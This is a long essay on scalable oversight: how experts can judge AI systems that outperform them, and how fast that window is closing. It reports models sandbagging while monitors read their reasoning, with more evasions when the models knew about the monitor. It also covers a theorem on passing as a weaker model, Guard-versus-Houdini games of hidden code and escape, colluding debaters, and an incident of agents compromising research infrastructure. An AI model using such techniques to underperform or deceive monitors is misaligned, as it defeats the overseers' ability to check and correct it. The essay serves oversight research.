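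The windows of years in chess, months in Go and weeks in mathematics don't establish a shrinking trend, because they measure different things. The chess and Go figures measure how long experts could judge single moves unaided. The two-month figure for mathematics measures how long human understanding lasted, and experts can still judge some single results. Poker is the only other field with a date for the end of human understanding, which came after seven years, but that figure concerns betting frequencies rather than a proof. Unaided judgment in poker and protein structure doesn't fit a shrinking trend either, since neither field had a window, although they reached parity 12 years apart.

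Comparing only the windows that have already closed would make recent ones look shorter even if nothing had changed, because a recent window can have closed only if it was short. A window that opened in September 2026 can have an end date by early December only if it lasted less than three months. If another opened at the same time and is going to last 20 years, it can appear in the table only as "not reached". Chess has had decades in which a long window could be observed.

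Still, if speed of improvement matters as much as chess and Go suggest, faster progress should shorten the windows. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said software engineering was in a "centaur phase" that could be "very brief", perhaps only a few years, according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026). That would be shorter than the 11 to 26 years that people could still help chess engines after parity. But this is a forecast, and the programming contests in the table did not test teams of people and AI.

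To measure a trend, researchers would have to test experts on planted errors in several fields, starting at parity and repeating the test every few months. None of the seven fields has such a record.

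## Methods that help a weaker judge assess a stronger system

Experts who can no longer judge an AI system's output on their own may still be able to with help. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried searching for contradictions between outputs, having an AI critic point out flaws, letting two systems argue in front of the judge, and training a strong model on a weak model's labels. They ran the first experiments before 2025, and in several later ones they applied a harder test by checking whether the judge ends up more accurate than someone who simply trusts the AI.

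### Contradictions between a system's own outputs

In a consistency check, the judge asks a system related questions whose right answers must fit together, without needing to know any of those answers. Fluri and colleagues imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Its forecast for Argentina getting through the group stage must then be at least 50%, since no team can win the tournament otherwise. If that forecast is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, although the judge can't tell which.

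In general, the judge needs a rule of the form

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold

where the x's are questions and the y's are their right answers. The tester looks for questions that satisfy P but whose answers from the model break Q. A single case proves an error.

The rotation test described earlier checks one such rule. Another rule is that the evaluation should stay the same after a forced move, because playing the only legal move can't change who is winning. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after a forced move in about 200 of 400,000 positions (0.05%). Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produced the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling did.

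Checking a model's answers for contradictions also works where nobody knows the right answer. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after researchers added crimes to the suspect's history. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well contradict themselves less.

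Passing these checks proves very little. A chess program that called every position equal would pass all of them, and so would a forecaster whose wrong forecasts were consistent with each other. The judge also needs to know a rule that links the answers. Chess and probability have plenty of such rules, but it is hard to think of many for a business plan.

### AI critics and the people who read them

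An AI critic reads another system's output and lists possible flaws, and a person decides which of them are real. This can save a great deal of work, as it did when AI models found problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft within hours. But the person doesn't necessarily improve the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT, a critic from 2024, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

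Their own experiment, at Google DeepMind, divided the work differently. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that answer. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

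On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI rater was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, where it was right about 92.4% of the time:

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

This beat both the AI and the people, but only because the AI's confidence predicted its errors well.

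The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Accuracy rose significantly only when people saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual raters who saw this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a group without AI help. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they accepted its mistakes and did worse than the unassisted group.

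Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since these people worked later than the first group and could have taken part before. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

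In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose questions that were harder for their judges. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They saw its answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to test its answer.

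The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people found support for some of the claims in an answer and took it as support for the conclusion.

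The critic in this study was weak. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert. A 2026 model would surely write better suggestions, but a stronger model is also right more often, so people have more reason to believe it when it is wrong.

Ten other people answered the same questions without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer first lowered scores, but the AI's help evidently added little to what people could find by searching.

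### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and rebut each other, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Chess shows why debate could work. The judge can't examine every continuation of a move, but doesn't need to. One side defends the move, the other picks the reply it considers most damaging, and they continue until the position is simple enough for the judge to evaluate. If both sides play perfectly, that single line settles whether the move is good. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, summarises the corresponding result in complexity theory. Without debate, a judge with limited time can only check a written proof (the class NP). With ideal debaters, the same judge can settle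 any question in the class PSPACE, which includes who wins many games under perfect play.

Early experiments with human judges seemed to support this. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that researchers assign to it, and the assigned answer is right half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But the comparison favored debate, because a model in normal use argues for the answer it would give itself, which is usually right. In a 2024 study that let the consultant choose its answer, with weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage overall. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which a scalable oversight method had outperformed a consultant that chose its own answer.

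Their own first study was close to such a test. In it, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a language model and answered again. The model's direct answers were right on three of the four. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. This half scored 73% and the others 69%, and the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy. The arguments seemed to help on the questions where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

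Jain and colleagues included a similar condition, in which raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These raters were about as accurate as people with no help, and less accurate than people who saw only the evidence. They may have ignored the arguments.

Neither study trained its models to debate or allowed them several rounds, so longer debates between better debaters could still work. But even then, the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and some false positions may be easier to argue for than the truth.

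### Chess players advised by liars

*Deception Chess* describes a volunteer experiment from November 2023 that tested a weak judge under more realistic conditions. A player rated about 850 faced a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Three advisers, rated up to about 1,600, discussed every move with the player. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose.

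The player won. By the Elo formula, someone rated 850 should average about 0.09 points a game against an opponent rated 1,250, so the advice probably helped. The player also thought it had helped, and found judging suggested moves much easier than coming up with them. But afterwards the player assigned one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

That liar had planned to earn trust with good advice and betray it later, but the program played so badly that he never got the chance. At one point he made up a warning that the queen might get trapped. The danger was real, and the warning saved the player from a move the honest adviser had recommended. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a simple, winning pawn push, but it looked like a sacrifice, and everyone was too suspicious to accept it.

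In a second game, the player was a beginner and the advisers were rated about 1,900. The beginner lost after capturing a rook on a liar's advice while short of time. The advisers found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with someone so much weaker, so the honest one could offer only general principles, which a liar can do just as well.

The organiser completed only these two games. They are useful mainly as examples of how advice can go wrong, because two results from different players can't show how often a weak player would resist bad advice or how that rate changes with the gap in skill.

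A larger version could use programs for every role. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) had already proposed one, in which an AI player receives messages from either a friendly or a hostile adviser. The player knows the probability of each but not which one it has. Thousands of these games would be cheap to run, but they would measure how well a program resists bad advice, and people might do better or worse.

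### Strong students of weak teachers

In weak-to-strong training, researchers have a weak model label examples, with some mistakes, and train a stronger model on those labels. They know the correct answers but use them only at the end, to check whether the stronger model has become more accurate than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future system that people can't grade reliably.

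A student can beat its teachers if their mistakes are scattered. Suppose three teachers each label 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently. A student that learns to give the majority answer will be right whenever at least two of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

*Transcendence* (2024) studies chess models that outperform the players whose games they were trained on. It compares the effect to diverse teams of Go programs, which can beat a team of identical, individually stronger programs. A strong student model may also already know how to do the task, in which case even poor labels are enough to show it what people want.

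According to Mahran, students in the early experiments still performed well below their ability. Averaging also can't remove mistakes that all the teachers share. If all three misjudge the same kind of position, the student learns to misjudge it too, as happened with the Go network that learned from professionals and lost to AlphaGo Zero.

Confirming success is harder still. In the laboratory, researchers can check the student's answers against the withheld ones. If a system really were better than people, they would see only that it disagreed with its human labels on some questions, and would need another method to find out which answer was right.

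### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose every patient has a disease of the heart, lungs, gut or brain, and there is one specialist for each. For each patient, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the disease belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" supplies the right answer. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, and because the choice of specialist was random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Using only the cases with a "no",

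accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of options and q is the share of cases in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out.

If the system avoids the ruled-out option in 360 of 400 cases, q is 0.9, and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The system picks the option the specialist ruled out only when it is wrong, and that option accounts for one in three of its wrong answers because it chooses among three wrong options equally often. So if it picks the ruled-out option in 10% of cases, it must be wrong in about 30%.

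The price is precision. If A is the true accuracy and n the number of cases, the estimate has variance

(A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n

which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points in this example. With 400 known right answers, the margin would be 4.5 points. Matching that takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases, or about 1,540 here. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked a model to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The right answers in their sample put its accuracy at 19%, but the rulings-out put it at 11%, with a typical standard error of 16 points. On a larger set of medical abstracts, the two estimates were 70% and 69%.

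No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers used answer keys to rule out wrong answers, so every verdict was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any resulting change in q by K − 1. If wrong verdicts lowered q from 0.90 to 0.88 in the example, the estimate would fall from 70% to 64%.

The result is also an average, which doesn't show whether the system is right about any particular patient. Similarly, the chess program Crafty could rank world champions while misjudging many of their moves. And the method needs specialists who can still recognise what belongs to their own field, so it helps when a problem is too broad for any one expert, but not when the AI system detects signs of heart disease that heart specialists can't.

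### Oversight as a contest between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, whose task is to catch bad behaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, whose task is to misbehave without being caught. Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the standard Elo formula converts the difference between the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

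The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that a model's rating in a role stays flat below some minimum ability, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

Language models played all the roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion. In the debate game, a judge tries to pick the debater who is right. In the code game, Houdini hides a harmful behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects it. In the wargame, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the system's general ability is 400 points higher than the first Guard's.

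| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other methods, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Judges with more general ability judged more accurately, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions never got harder, so more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

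These estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, and whether stages help depends on the game. Suppose both ratings rise point for point with general ability. If neither role has a built-in advantage, a Guard 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time in one stage, while two stages of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If the game gives Guards a 300-point advantage, one stage succeeds 36% of the time, and two stages succeed 64% of the time each, or 41% together. With four stages, the overall success rate drops to 33% because there are more points at which oversight can fail.

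The figures depend heavily on the fitted lines. In the hidden-code games the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% chance of success unless the lines continue well beyond the tested models. Stronger Houdinis didn't hide their code any better, but they won more often because more of their programs worked.

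Engels and colleagues also assume that the stages are independent. In practice, a flaw that the first Guard misses could make the next Guard untrustworthy and spoil every later stage. The models also misbehaved on instruction, which may be easier to catch than misbehaviour learned in training.

### Differences the judge cannot perceive

In October 2026 Mahran argued that there are some things no judge can assess by relying on a system's behaviour, however wide or narrow the gap in ability between judge and system. Mahran starts from the observation that if two things look exactly the same to a judge, the judge has to give them the same verdict.

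Suppose a judge can read only the first digit of a two-digit number, so 41 and 47 look identical. The judge tests other readers by showing them a number and asking for another that looks the same to the judge. A reader who sees both digits can pass by answering 40 in either case, but so can a reader who sees only the first digit, so the judge can't tell these two readers apart. A reader who can't tell 4 from 7 will fail if the judge tries both 41 and 71, because this reader has to give the same answer to both and one of the answers will be wrong.

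Mahran proves this in general. If the judge tries every case, a pass shows that the system can make at least the distinctions the judge can make, but it can't rule out that the system can make finer ones. This formalizes Manheim's point that a grandmaster couldn't necessarily tell a slightly superhuman chess program from a vastly superhuman one.

The asymmetry matters most when a safety test is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that imitates a weaker one exactly will pass as the weaker one, whatever questions the tester asks. If the imitation is imperfect, a more discerning judge may notice the difference, but asking harder questions doesn't make a judge more discerning. Adding a second judge helps only if it can detect differences the first can't, so adding copies of the same judge doesn't help.

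A second source of information can help in the same way. A model may control what it writes in its reasoning but not what a system log records. If the tester compares the two, the model can hide only what the log also misses. Comparing the model's reasoning with its answer is a weaker check because the model writes both. In a 2025 experiment that Mahran discusses, models underperformed on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2–6% of the successful attempts to underperform when the models had no information about it and 16–36% when they did.

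Testers can also change the model itself, so the limit no longer applies. Another 2025 study added random noise to the internal weights of models instructed to underperform. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these models' scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted their underperformance before it damaged their ability.

The theorem establishes that a sharper system can pass as a weaker one, but not that a real model could work out how, which would require a good deal of information about the judge. It also assumes that the system carries no memory from one question to the next. The ability to tell things apart doesn't establish competence either, since a program that copied back every number would pass the judge's test without understanding anything.

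The limit also depends on what the judge sees. Mahran notes that two things shown side by side count as a new input, so the judge may be able to spot a problem in the pair even if each looks fine alone. In a consistency check, for example, a chess player may see nothing wrong with Leela's evaluation of a position or of its mirror image until the two evaluations appear together.

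## How much time is left for oversight based on human judgment

The time researchers have to improve these methods depends on how fast AI systems are pulling ahead of the people who judge them. The most widely quoted measure of that speed is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

### METR's estimate of the pace

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and times the people. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts success from the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up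 to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's old estimate was seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and someone has to identify the failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running a model several times and looking for disagreement may therefore miss many of its failures.

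The tests are also becoming too easy for the models. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. By March, those tasks could hardly distinguish between the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

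Some of METR's newer tasks have no automatic score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own researchers do the rating, so if models become better than those researchers at designing evaluations, METR will need another way to score this task.

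### The doubling calculation

AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad 16 months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To see how far models might advance in a period of that length, divide it by the doubling time:

growth in task length = 2^(months / doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold in 16 months, from 27 hours to about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks. An oversight method tested on tasks lasting a few days would then have to work on projects lasting months. With the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow only about fivefold over the same period.

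The growth figure is more certain than the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the growth over 16 months between about 16-fold and 31-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 or 62 hours.

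Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. It is hard to find out whether difficulty also levels off, or rises steeply, somewhere between 27 and 590 hours, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 590 hours would take 59,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work.

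The calculation is useful for a year or two at most. The shortest estimate of how long unaided judgment lasted in chess, counted from Deep Blue's match, is seven years. Task length would double 23 times in that period, growing from 27 hours to about 140,000 working years, and nobody can plan for tasks that long.

### Longer tasks and less checkable ones

A long task can be easy to check. Rebuilding a 16,000-line program would take an engineer several weeks, but a computer can compare the copy's outputs with the original's in minutes. Advice on which of two research projects to fund might take one sentence, but it could be years before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

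METR's main tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, so the time horizon mostly measures progress on work that can be checked without human judgment. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Developers can train models directly on tasks with automatic checks, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in two fields with such tasks, programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where correctness is harder to verify.

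Results from everyday research fit this picture. OpenAI estimated that, from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks its coding agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations of METR's horizons, at 80% reliability, are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. He concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. That may be right, but OpenAI's estimated success rate on the shorter tasks still doubled in seven months.

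AI already does part of the judging in these measurements. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier decided whether an agent had succeeded, judging only tasks whose real outcome it could find. People were still useful, since the post also reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much work people have to check. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, which is sensible for measuring ability, but someone still has to check a thousand answers. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked. In GDPval, grading took about 27% as long as doing the work. If that ratio held here, and agents worked at human speed, checking everything would take 84% of a researcher's day. METR finds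 that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so checking everything would probably take more than a researcher's full day.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace could change if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

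METR compared Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 with those from March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, and METR did not determine which.

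If experts can follow a system until it is a fixed distance ahead of them, doubling the speed of progress halves the time they have left to judge its output. Sixteen months would become 8, or between 5 and 12 across METR's range. This reduction shouldn't be added to the doubling calculation, because the 3.6-month figure comes from recent models and probably already includes some of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

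Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to keep the evidence from accelerating other developers. METR was able to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This warning also came late, since METR published it on 5 November, about one doubling after 15 July.

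### How early the outside checks began

The most reliable outside checks described above existed long before the AI systems they came to judge.

| Check | Began | Expert-level system it judged | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish chess rating list | 1984 | Rybka, 2006 | 22 years |
| CASP | 1994 | AlphaFold2, 2020 | 26 years |
| Lean | 2013 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs, 2026 | 13 years |

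CASP's founders wanted to know which of their colleagues' claims were true, and Leonardo de Moura started Lean to help people verify software and mathematics. None of them built these checks for superhuman AI, so it was mostly luck that the checks existed long before they were needed for it. The long lead times don't show that a good check takes 13 years to build.

Tests that developers built when AI was already close to expert level have quickly lost their usefulness. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in early 2026. GDPval appeared in autumn 2025, and by the following April the best model was near the highest score possible given how often its graders disagree.

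AI can now do much of the work of building tests. Anthropic's staff and Claude rewrote the Riemann proof in five days, and models can write test inputs or proof-checking software. But starting early also helps keep a test independent of the answer it will judge, which speed can't replace. Experts had examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof to fit it to, and CASP's experimenters measure protein structures without knowing what a program will predict. People lose some of that independence if they write the test after seeing the system's answer or let the same system write it.

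### Checks for research, advice and AI safety

For research ideas, the nearest equivalent is to run the experiment. Si and colleagues did this for 43 ideas, spending about 100 hours on each. That is feasible for small projects about language models but not for a ten-year programme in biology.

Randomised trials can test advice, but they need thousands of patients to detect a modest improvement in survival. OpenAI's HealthBench and Harvey's legal benchmark are cheaper, but they grade answers against criteria written by experts, so a system can lose marks for a correct answer that goes beyond what those experts knew.

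In safety work, the important question is often how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Incidents provide some answers. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system and tightened the controls. Such an incident is an outside check, but it comes only after the failure, and a sufficiently bad failure might leave nobody able to act on what was learned.

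METR's inspections come earlier, but they rely on expert judgment and on whatever access the company allows. A team could get closer to a blind contest by hiding known flaws in a model and asking other researchers to find them, since the team would know what the flaws were. But it could plant only flaws that someone had already thought of. Before 2022, for example, nobody would have known to plant a failure to recognize rings of stones in a Go program.

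### Whether human judgment can keep up

People may be able to keep judging AI output if checking it stays easier than producing it, however capable AI becomes. Marro and colleagues assume it will when they ask people to rule on a single alleged error instead of a whole proof. The Riemann proof supports this assumption, but people had to read only about twenty lines because Lean checked everything else. No comparable program exists to check the claim that a model will never deceive its users, which covers every situation the model might meet.

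A second argument is that people can't become obsolete as judges because they are the final authority on what they want. Braverman argues something close to this about the importance of theorems, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The argument holds for choosing goals, but people can't always tell whether an answer meets them. A patient knows better than any program whether an extra year of life is worth a painful treatment, but she may not know whether the treatment will give her that year. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved wrong answers although they knew they wanted right ones. Even stating the goal can take expertise, as the Yang–Mills committee found when it had to strengthen OpenAI's theorem.

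Others hope to extend human judgment through AI judges, with each trusted model checking the next. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt that alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions, would advance as fast as the models' other abilities. OpenAI also writes that it can't assume it will.

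Suppose people need a new trusted AI judge each time the horizon doubles. At the current pace, they would need ten judges in three years. If each step in this chain has an independent 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.5% of the time, and nobody can measure an AI judge's reliability that precisely on work without an answer key.

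The best reply is that later judges could repair the chain by re-examining what earlier ones approved, much as newer engines exposed errors in Jon Edwards's old correspondence games. This would work only if someone had kept the records and the decision could be reversed. It would not help if the early mistake was to trust a judge that hides its own errors, because that judge would help choose its successors.

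The most urgent view is that people must act now to use or extend the time in which they can still judge AI output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks time is running out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

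Naam's figures are the strongest evidence that human judgment will remain useful for longer. If agents still fail at most half-day research tasks without help, people may have years before AI overtakes them at choosing research directions or designing safety tests. METR's finding that models were still poor at designing evaluations also supports this. But even if people do have years, there is little reason to put off developing new checks. In protein prediction and mathematics, people had agreed on what counts as a right answer, and the checks still had more than a decade to mature before AI systems depended on them. Safety researchers have no such agreement yet, and they can test a new check against human judgment only while that judgment is still good.

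### Slowing development to gain time

One proposal is to slow AI development so that human judgment remains useful for oversight for longer. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers showing that their safeguards work before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

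Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in the text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is calculated by checking the model's predictions against the text, without human grading, so it can still be measured after people can no longer grade the model's output, but it doesn't show whether they have reached that point.

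A limit on perplexity could also leave much of a model's ability unrestricted. Developers can improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful work instead of for predicting text. This works best where a computer can score the answers, as in programming and mathematics. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became even better than people in those fields.

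A limit meant to preserve human judgment could depend on a direct test of that judgment. Before each increase in capability, a developer would have to show that experts using their normal tools still catch an agreed share of errors planted in the current model's work. Developers could game this test by planting easy errors, so someone else would have to choose the errors.

A limit also has to cover more than one model. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Computing use for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Getting rival companies to accept the same limits will be even harder, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

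If they did agree, and the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to a year, the 4.4 doublings that now take 16 months would take about 53 months. That is still only a third of the time between the start of Lean and the proofs it checked in 2026.
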